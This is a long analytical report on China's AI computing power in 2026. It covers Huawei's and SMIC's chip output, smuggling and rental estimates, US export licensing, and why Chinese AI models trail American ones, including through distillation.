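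China is fairly strong in chip packaging. Foreign chip companies have outsourced packaging to Chinese firms for decades, and American rules don't cover many of the machines for LogicFolding, the next technique Huawei wants to use. LogicFolding stacks two or more layers of processor so that SMIC's larger transistors take up less area. Huawei is starting with phone chips in 2026 and plans to use it in an Ascend chip in 2030. The Ascend chip comes later because too few large processors work. If 70% of phone processors work, about half of all two-layer stacks have two good layers. For the 800-square-millimetre processor, only 1–2% would. Nvidia plans to stack its own processors in 2028, with much smaller transistors.

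### The case for faster replacement

The strongest reason to distrust these forecasts is that past ones were too low. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire treated 800,000 from Huawei alone as a very aggressive assumption, twice the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about 800,000. Much of the unexpected output relied on foreign processors and memory that Huawei had already obtained, so it is weaker evidence about what Chinese factories can do. But the Shenzhen prototype also appeared earlier than outsiders expected. ASML's chief executive had said China would need "many, many years" to build such a machine.

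In September, Huawei also moved the launch of its Ascend 960DT forward from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, with the 970 to follow in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. The earlier launch will help customers who need powerful chips, but it may add little to the total computing power Huawei can produce. The 960DT has roughly twice the computing power of the 950DT, but also twice the memory, at 288 gigabytes. As long as the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits production, Huawei can make only half as many 960DTs as 950DTs from the same supply, with about the same total computing power.

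Huawei is making the most progress in memory speed. The memory in its planned 980 chip should move data almost 75% faster than that in Nvidia's Rubin, according to preliminary specifications reported by Inc. Russia, though the 980 would have only about 40% of Rubin's 8-bit computing power. However, Rubin is a 2026 design, and the 980 is due in 2029.

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips so closely that they work almost like one machine. Huawei sells a system with 384, has planned one with 8,192 for late 2026, and says its technology will soon allow clusters of 100,000. More than 1,000 of its 910C systems are in use, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026).

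Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best in large systems, but adds that the chips in the 8,192-chip system can't all communicate with each other at full speed. Software has to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. The 384-chip system also uses nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia one, although China has plenty of electricity. Clusters can help a developer get more out of its chips, but they don't increase the number of chips in the country, and each large cluster leaves fewer for everyone else.

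DeepSeek's plans show both the demand for Huawei's chips and the shortage of them. The company intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That would be half of all the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, and equivalent to about 80,000 Nvidia H100s. Outlook Business reports that Huawei could need more than a year to deliver them. DeepSeek plans to use the chips to run its models, but still trains largely on Nvidia hardware. Its earlier attempt to train a model on Ascend chips failed, even with Huawei's engineers on site.

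Such customers could still help Huawei catch up. DeepSeek worked with Huawei's engineers before it released its V4 model in April 2026, and in late November it published software tuned for the 950DT. Nvidia's software became good partly because leading AI companies kept finding its faults, and Chinese developers can now do the same for Huawei. Better software would raise the useful output of chips already installed, and counts of wafers or H100e would not include that gain.

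CXMT has the money to expand. It made a profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier, and it is building or planning factories that could double its capacity to more than 600,000 wafers a month. A Shanghai plant for stacking and packaging HBM is due by the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* says that Alibaba's chip unit and Cambricon could put CXMT's HBM3E in commercial products in 2027. But CXMT earned its profits by selling ordinary memory at very high prices. While those prices last, it gives up a lot of profit on every wafer it moves to HBM, where most of the output is still unusable, so Beijing may have to push it to switch.

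SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes observers who call the move to domestic chips irreversible. But the AI-related products that Zhao credited for the growth were controllers, specialty memory and power-management chips, which don't need SMIC's most advanced process. The results show strong demand for Chinese chips in general, but they are little help in estimating how many Ascend processors SMIC can make.

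### Winning the home market with few chips

Chinese companies supplied less than half of China's AI chips by value in 2025. Morgan Stanley expects them to supply 86% of a $67 billion market by 2030, according to Reporter.gr's *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»*. Bernstein estimated that Nvidia's share could fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8%. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2026 that it had already dropped to zero, and he concluded that American policy had largely backfired.

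These shares are compatible with Epoch AI's 4%, because domestic suppliers' share of the Chinese market depends on how many foreign chips enter the country. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's domestic production of AI computing power, which implies a total of 1.1 million H100e in 2026. If Chinese companies imported another 1.1 million, domestic suppliers would have half the market. If they imported only 180,000, domestic suppliers would have 86% with the same output, and China would add 42% less computing power. In both cases Chinese production is less than 5% of Nvidia's.

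Shares by value can also mislead because shortages raise prices. The 950PR cost about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 and more than 80,000 by September, according to Ámbito's *Con Huawei al frente, los fabricantes chinos de chips aumentaron su precio*. The 950DT's list price has passed 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000. Nvidia's B300 costs roughly $40,000 and has nearly seven times the 950DT's 4-bit computing power and twice its memory speed. Few buyers would choose the 950DT at that price if they could freely buy the B300.

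Beijing is responsible for part of the chip shortage. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that its refusal of Nvidia's H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, because China needed the computing power so badly. A year later, Beijing was still keeping out most of the better H200s that Washington had licensed. It seems willing to accept a worse shortage now to guarantee customers for Huawei.

Sales at home could eventually help Chinese companies make better chips. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, which would give it more to spend on development. SMIC was using 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter and raising its prices, according to James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. But a company can profit from a protected market while remaining years behind the world leader. Huang may be right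 that Nvidia has lost the Chinese market, but that doesn't show that China has replaced Nvidia's chips.

### Did the controls cause the drive for self-sufficiency?

China's government set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and made them a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, argues that American controls can't have started China's drive to make its own chips, because they began to take shape only after 2019. It also argues that the controls have made the drive harder to complete.

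CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* accepts that China's subsidies predate the controls but argues that the controls made China intensify its efforts. It says Beijing used to spend mostly on factories, because it assumed Chinese companies could keep buying Western technology, and now spends huge sums on research to replace that technology. The founding of Aishengna, which makes immersion machines, in August 2023 fits this account, since Japan and the Netherlands joined the American controls on chipmaking equipment that year.

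The two accounts are mostly about different questions, one about when the effort began and the other about how hard China has tried since, and the 2014 date settles only the first. The clearest change since the controls is in who buys Chinese chips. State money paid for factories, but Alibaba and Tencent kept buying better foreign chips, and Nvidia still had two thirds of the market in 2024. Alibaba and Tencent have since placed large orders with Huawei. They very probably ordered sooner because of the controls, but Beijing was also pressing buyers, so it is impossible to say how much sooner.

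Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and H200 after Washington had cleared them. This supports FDD's view that Beijing wants independence whatever Washington does, since loosening the controls should have weakened the drive for independence if they were its main cause. But Beijing would also have discouraged purchases if the controls had convinced it that American supply was unreliable, because a later licence wouldn't restore that trust.

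Huawei's products suggest that the controls have made China both more self-sufficient and less capable. Huawei built the 910C when it could get processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. The 950 contains far more Chinese technology but has about a third less computing power than the 910C.

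## How many restricted chips China obtains by smuggling, licensed purchase and rental

Chinese factories will probably make AI chips equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s in 2026, but Chinese companies can already use several times that much computing power. Most of the difference comes from American-designed chips. Chinese companies bought some of these legally, got others through smugglers, and rent many more in foreign data centres. Legal sales are fairly easy to count because they appear in company accounts. Rentals are harder to count, and estimates of smuggling depend largely on guesses about how many chips went undetected.

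### Two ways to estimate smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) separately estimates how many chips are diverted from legitimate supply chains and how many smuggled chips then reach users in China.

The diversion estimate starts from court documents and press investigations of cases in 2024 and 2025. The alleged cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for nine tenths of the H100e total. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, including its co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion of technology to China. Epoch AI converts that to about 141,000 H100e. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If the missing 50,000 all went to China, they would account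 for 111,000 H100e.

No court has ruled on either case. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List in November 2026, and the government has confirmed a criminal investigation, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. The Supermicro indictment explicitly states that $510 million of servers reached China, and other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion did. Nobody has shown publicly where Megaspeed's missing chips are. Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips.

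To account for undetected smuggling, it then assumes that investigators and reporters have detected about 25% of the total, with a plausible range of 10–80% (a footnote gives 10–60%). The central guess draws on research into tax evasion, where the detection rate is about 25%, and corporate fraud, where it is about 33%.

The midpoints of the ranges for the two big cases, plus the smaller cases, add up to about 190,000 H100e. Epoch AI allows about 20% for exaggerated or mistaken reports, which leaves roughly 150,000. Dividing that by the guessed detection rate gives the total, so the total depends heavily on the guess.

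| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total through 2025 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 H100e |
| 25% | 610,000 H100e |
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e |

Epoch AI's full simulation of diversion gives a median of 530,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Uncertainty about the share of smuggled chips that are detected can account for almost all of that range. If that share is assumed to be 25%, each newly discovered chip raises the estimate by four chips, so a successful investigation makes smuggling look like a bigger problem.

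The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Newspaper reporters found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and nearly 100 shops a month later. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each moving between about 200 and 12,000 chips. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would handle 120,000 chips. If that were about 82% of all smuggled chips, the share Epoch AI assumes passes through such sellers, the total for the year would be about 146,000. Epoch AI's full calculation for 2024 and 2025 gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

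Combining the two estimates gives Epoch AI's main result, a median of 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the time. The combined range is narrower than the range of either estimate because errors in separate estimates partly cancel out. But both estimates draw on some of the same press reports, so they may share some errors, and the true uncertainty is probably wider.

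### Other estimates and the customs records

The first careful estimate of chip smuggling into China came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds an estimate for 2025.

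| | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |

Epoch AI's H100e figures are about 54% higher in both years. Roughly half of that gap comes from counting more chips, and the rest from assuming smugglers carried newer ones. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, whose B200 has about 2.5 times the H100's computing power. ChinaTalk's own total is 452,000 H100e, because it counts each of the 140,000 CNAS chips as one H100e. About a third of those chips were probably older A100s, so a total of 415,000 would be more consistent.

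The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for the resale part of its estimate. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100 equivalents after news of the Supermicro case.

Customs records provide a check on the smuggling estimate that doesn't require assuming what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Chinese importers may have little reason to hide restricted American chips from customs, because selling them is legal inside China. At the Supermicro case's average of about $17,700 per H100e, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for about 180,000 H100e, more than a quarter of the median smuggling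 estimate.

Such mismatches can also arise without smuggling. If a server travels through a third port, the two governments may name different trading partners, and not every server contains restricted chips. The gap is therefore evidence of large-scale smuggling through Malaysia, but it does not measure the amount. Individual shipments are much harder to document. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth a total of $13.4 million, or 0.4% of the customs gap.

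Malaysia began requiring export permits for AI chips after the United States threatened to restrict Malaysia's own supply. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Some of the trade may have moved elsewhere. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that smuggling still provides about 22% of China's AI computing power in 2026, Mint reports.

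### What Washington approved and what arrived

Until 2025 most of China's legal purchases needed no licence, because Nvidia designed chips to fall just below the limits. ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that China had legally bought foreign chips equivalent to about 460,000 H100s since 2020. Nearly half of that computing power came from 1.5 million H20s. The estimate has a fairly narrow range (395,000 to 570,000) because Nvidia and AMD report their sales.

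Licensed sales of the H200 were supposed to add much more. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licensing records (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. If all 879,000 were H200s, they would provide as much computing power as all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

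The January licensing rule could have had an even larger effect. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimated that sales at the maximum the rule allowed would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected level for 2026. Commerce approved far fewer chips than that maximum. It approved all 150,000 chips that Tencent requested, but only 75,000 of the about 950,000 that Alibaba requested.

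Most of the approved chips did not arrive. The committee's records mark them "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). None had reached a Chinese buyer by May, and in July a Commerce official told the committee that very few had shipped. Sales then picked up. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200s sold to China in the three months to October, before it stopped all shipments, including licensed ones, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

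At $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 H200s, or about 11% of the number approved. That makes the earlier press report of 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong hard to believe, since those would be worth about $15 billion. Some of the chips may also have counted as sales before Beijing let them into the mainland.

Chinese companies also have another legal source of chips that these records don't include. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which are meant mainly for gaming and design, and used them for AI. The cards fall just under the legal limits.

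### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in most other countries. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Chinese customers had reserved much of the computing power for five to seven years.

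The cloud companies don't disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers. In April ChinaTalk estimated the total at about 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, by adding up known projects and allowing for undiscovered ones. The Institute for Progress put rentals at 24% of China's AI computing power in October. ChinaTalk's newer model, from November, gives about a fifth, or roughly 1.2 million H100e. The shares differ more than the amounts because the three estimates are based on different totals for China.

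Rented chips are more valuable to a frontier developer than their share suggests. They include the newest Nvidia chips and are in much larger clusters than most Chinese-made chips. In ChinaTalk's model, they make up a third of the computing power that Chinese companies can use to train the most advanced AI models.

One drawback of renting servers abroad is that training data can be hard to move to them. In 2025 four Chinese engineers who had rented about 300 servers in Malaysia flew there with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months.

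The November 2026 rule requires a licence for large rentals to Chinese companies outside the United States. ChinaTalk estimates that, by the end of 2028, every 10% of China's rented computing power that the rule stops will delay China in reaching a given level of frontier computing power by a little over a month. Stopping half of the rentals would therefore delay China by five or six months. The delay to Chinese models could be shorter.

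Most of the rentals that outsiders can see should be easy to police, because about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, Malaysia. The larger uncertainty is how the US government will use its discretion. Data centres don't need a licence for chips that only run commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose the next video in an app. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs such systems and also develops advanced AI models. ChinaTalk thinks ByteDance is the customer that provides 69% of the revenue of DayOne, which operates two of the three Johor sites.

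For now, the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States either. King (2026) calculated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be adding more than 60% to China's AI computing power.

The day after the rule took effect, the Malaysian arm of Damac, a data-centre company that provides Alibaba with infrastructure, gave up its deposit on a $49 million land deal, Mint reports. The Commerce Department had already returned applications from ByteDance and Alibaba to install 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Southeast Asia, without acting on them. Those chips would have nearly doubled China's rented supply.

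Data-centre owners can replace some of their Chinese customers with American ones, who are short of chips. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that rents chips to ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its customers by mid-2027. But a rule against rental could increase smuggling, because people in the industry expect some small operators with only Chinese customers to smuggle their chips into China.

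### Why the totals differ

Estimates of all the AI computing power available to Chinese companies range from under 3 million to about 6 million H100e.

| Estimate | Date | Total | Of which rented |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | 2.8 million | 1.03 million |
| Institute for Progress | October 2026 | 4.6 million | About 1.1 million |
| ChinaTalk, newer model | November 2026 | About 6 million | About 1.2 million |

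(The November total follows from ChinaTalk's figures for the amount and share rented. The rented amount in the second row follows from the Institute for Progress's total and its 24% share.)

Without rentals, the three estimates are about 1.8, 3.5 and 4.8 million. Growth explains part of the difference. 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026) reports that China's official count of its AI computing power rose 146% in the year to September 2026. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* gives an industry forecast of 88% for the calendar year. At those rates, 1.8 million in April would have become 2.6–3.1 million by November. The Institute for Progress's 3.5 million is not far above that range, but ChinaTalk's newer estimate of 4.8 million is, so ChinaTalk's method must have changed as well.

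The official count is 2,592 exaflops, or 2,592 billion billion operations per second. Dividing that by the H100's 8-bit rating gives only 1.3 million H100 equivalents. But if the officials counted 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs half as fast, the total is 2.6 million.

ChinaTalk checked its April total by estimating how much computing Chinese AI companies need. *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* concluded that they needed at least 558,000 H100e and assumed that 20% of all chips were working at any time, which again gives a total of 2.8 million. This match is only limited support for the April total, because the article considers any rate from 10%, which would give 5.6 million, to 30%, which would give 1.9 million, plausible.

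Estimates of China's share of the world total also appear to conflict because only some include rentals. In Epoch AI's customs-based data, about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e was 14% of the roughly 20 million in the world, but China's share was 9% without rentals.

### Does leakage end a restriction's effect?

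Smuggled servers can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. For a company that can get as many as it wants at that price, the ban works like a tariff of 50–100%, except that the markup goes to smugglers instead of a government. Smuggled chips are also worse value than legal ones, because Nvidia won't service them, which is a particular problem in large clusters.

The estimates suggest that the supply of chips through smuggling and rental is far from unlimited. If it were unlimited, a refusal to sell would act like a steep tax. China once provided 20–25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If it had kept a similar share of the world's AI computing power, it would have had 4–5 million H100e in April 2026. By ChinaTalk's estimate it had 2.8 million, or 57–71% of that. Without smuggling and rental it would have had 1.4 million, or 27–34%.

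The comparison is crude, since Chinese companies might not have matched the huge American investments of the past few years. But it suggests that leakage doubled China's computing power and still left a shortage of at least a quarter. The percentage loss of output would be smaller than the percentage shortage. In the production function used earlier, with a weight of 0.5 and an elasticity of 0.5, having 30% of the normal supply reduces output by 54%, while having 64% reduces it by only 22%, so leakage on this scale would spare China about three fifths of the lost output.

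Rhodium Group reached a similar result by modelling strict enforcement against smuggling and rental, together with an end to H200 licences. With these measures, the American lead in computing power in 2027 would be 12-fold instead of 6-fold. By 2030 the lead would be anywhere from 5-fold to 17-fold, depending mainly on how many chips China can make itself. Smuggling, rental and licensed purchases matter most in the next few years, while Chinese production is small.

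Frontier developers need more chips each year, so leaks also have to grow to keep weakening the controls as much. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled computing power tripled from 2024 to 2025, which was more than enough to keep up. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress expected rentals to rise from about 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If smuggling and rentals both kept growing like that, the controls would gradually come to raise Chinese developers' costs rather than limit their computing power, even with every rule still in force.

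Brown pointed out that the US government can cut off access to rented chips, but not to chips already in China. Some Southeast Asian rental contracts let the provider end the service if US rules change. An agency that catches a smuggler a year later usually cannot recover the chips.

Enforcement has been small compared with the trade. In 2025 the United States had eight export-control officers posted abroad, only one of them in Southeast Asia. Congress has funded an increase to 20 by the end of 2026, and the president has requested funding for 65 a year later. Politics can also hinder enforcement. According to press reports cited by Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and delayed blacklisting Megaspeed for months.

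## Whether fewer chips have meant weaker AI models

Smuggling and rental have eased China's chip shortage without ending it. Chinese AI models trail American ones, as one would expect, but by less than the hardware figures suggest. According to Epoch AI, about 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. The gap between leading developers is wider. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, even counting chips that the Chinese companies rent abroad.

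The 16-fold figure is the better one to compare with model performance, because frontier developers use only a minority of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's computing power at about 1.7 million H100e, less than a tenth of the world total.

### How far Chinese models trail

Most estimates of the gap rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A benchmark stops being useful once models get nearly everything right, often within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) solves this by linking many benchmarks together. If models A and B took different tests but model C took both, C's results show which test is harder, and so how A compares with B. The method compares all models and tests at once in this way and places them on a single scale. Epoch AI uses it to build its Capabilities Index.

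On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The newest estimates are close to that average, with 80,000 Hours putting the gap at six and a half months in December 2026.

The estimated gap in months between Chinese and American models depends partly on how analysts treat the time between releases. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 in December, and American models scored 148 in April and 153 in June. The gap is eight months counting from the April model and six counting from the June one. A line drawn between the two American scores gives about seven. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers fitted lines for this reason.

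The gap in ability can also grow while the gap in months stays steady. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on its index since September 2024, so a seven-month lag equals about 8 points. But it also found that in the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 8 points behind with a lag of only four months. That suggests the frontier had sped up, although releases are too irregular to give an exact rate. The research group METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If the whole frontier doubled its speed, a seven-month gap would cover twice as much progress.

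Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, called the gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). But a small percentage lead can still amount to months of progress. On Epoch AI's index, where OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 152, a 2.7% lead would be about 4 points, or three and a half months of progress at 14 points a year. Stanford used a different measure, so this is only an illustration.

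Rankings also change quickly after a release. Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). In November, the best American model scored 65 on that index and the best Chinese model scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* notes that Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, which slightly lowered the Chinese models' standing.

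### How better algorithms weaken a chip restriction

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. If one company needs ten units of computing power to build a model today, a rival with one unit can build an equally good model once the requirement has fallen to a tenth. Ho and colleagues' framework puts the fall at about sixfold a year, so the rival would wait about 15 months. If its own computing power also tripled every year, it would wait less than 10. In general, the delay in years is

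t = ln R / (ln p + ln c)

R is the leader's computing power divided by the rival's when the leader reaches the capability. Each year, the computing power needed for that capability falls by a factor of p and the rival's computing power grows by a factor of c.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | 10-fold disadvantage, rival's compute constant | 10-fold disadvantage, rival's compute triples yearly | 16-fold disadvantage, rival's compute triples yearly |
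|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25.2 months | 12.6 months | 15.1 months |
| 6-fold | 15.4 months | 9.6 months | 11.5 months |
| 20-fold | 9.2 months | 6.7 months | 8.1 months |
| 60-fold | 6.7 months | 5.3 months | 6.4 months |

The delay depends on the logarithm of R, so a large change in hardware changes it only a little. With a sixfold fall and a yearly tripling, the doubling of the American lead in hardware that Rhodium Group expects from strict enforcement would add just under three months to the delay.

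The formula assumes that the rival learns of each improvement as soon as the leader does and can use it equally well. It also assumes that both devote the same share of their computing power to the model, and that the rates stay constant. Some of these assumptions are doubtful. Epoch AI warns that relaxing the assumptions behind estimates of algorithmic progress could change some of those estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Much of the measured progress may also come from better training data, or from a few methods that help most in very large training runs. A developer with few chips would gain less from those methods, so its delay would be longer than the table shows.

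Other assumptions err in the opposite direction. The sixfold rate may be too slow for a follower, because repeating something is usually easier than doing it first. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the computing power needed for a capability falls once that capability has been achieved. Its data give 16-fold or 60-fold a year depending on the method, and its author expects about 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 2-fold and 200-fold. For a 16-fold disadvantage and a yearly tripling, those rates give a delay of anywhere from 5 to 19 months. The observed gap falls within that range, but the range is too wide to explain the gap.

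Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) states that recent gains in capability came mainly from algorithmic progress, though computing power might still be the most important resource for AI research. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. That is less than a fifth of the number used to train Grok 4.

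Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, also published the pretraining losses of the company's models, which measure how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140, as ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports. Kaplan attributes the rise to reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked.

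Gains of this kind still require chips. American companies now spend more than half of their computing power on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Companies also need chips to find better algorithms, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the speed of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 times research computing power to the power of 0.45. In that model, a company with equally good researchers but a sixteenth of the computing power makes progress at 29% of the leader's speed (16^−0.45). Such a company would keep falling further behind if it had to discover everything for itself, and Chinese developers have stayed close partly because they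 don't have to do so.

### Explanations for the small gap

The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should give American developers a lead of about 13 months. For a sixfold advantage, the table shows a lead of 11.5 months. The observed gap is about seven months, which is four to six months smaller than the hardware alone would suggest.

Part of the difference may come from how analysts date models. Epoch AI dates them from public release, but OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead to account for this.

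**Efficient design** became the popular explanation in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones. DeepSeek put its training cost at about $6 million, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. The $6 million covered only the final training run, not the earlier research, but DeepSeek's methods were real advances. Moonshot also credits Kimi K3's performance to changes in its architecture. But American companies can use published methods too, and they have more chips to use them on. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, cited by ChinaTalk, argues that there is no obvious reason why developers with little computing power would find such improvements faster than those with a lot. Efficiency helps explain how Chinese companies manage with so few chips, but it would narrow the gap only if they were better at it than their rivals.

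Followers benefit from knowing what works. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Chinese developers can also wait a few months and buy training data and practice tasks for much less than American companies paid.

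**Distillation** is a more direct way to follow a stronger model. A developer collects that model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. If the stronger model took a hundred attempts to solve a problem, the developer needs only the successful one, so it avoids much of the computation that reinforcement learning requires. In one experiment, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it was trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model, Hindustan Times reports.

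Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the Senate that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models (Toner (2026)). In September 2026 Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants the government to act against them, and Beijing denies the accusations. But Chinese developers have also discussed the practice. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred its AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because copying Claude could narrow the gap but was unlikely to help ByteDance overtake it.

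The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months, which would account for the whole difference. Saif Khan of the Center for Technology and Statecraft also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. But the 6.5-month estimate is based on a few experiments, including DeepSeek's, and it leaves almost none of the recovery to be explained by the other advantages of being a follower. The safest reading is that copying of all kinds makes up for around half of the hardware disadvantage, and that nobody has separated the effect of distillation from the rest.

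A better test began in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI hid more of their models' reasoning and got better at detecting distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this cut the data collected by distillers by 90–99%. If distillation narrows the gap by six months, the gap should grow by up to that much as Chinese companies run out of fresh material. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the gap could reach nine months. But the remote-access rule took effect in November, so analysts will struggle to separate its effects from those of the limits on distillation. Moonshot has also started distilling models from Google and Meta instead, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

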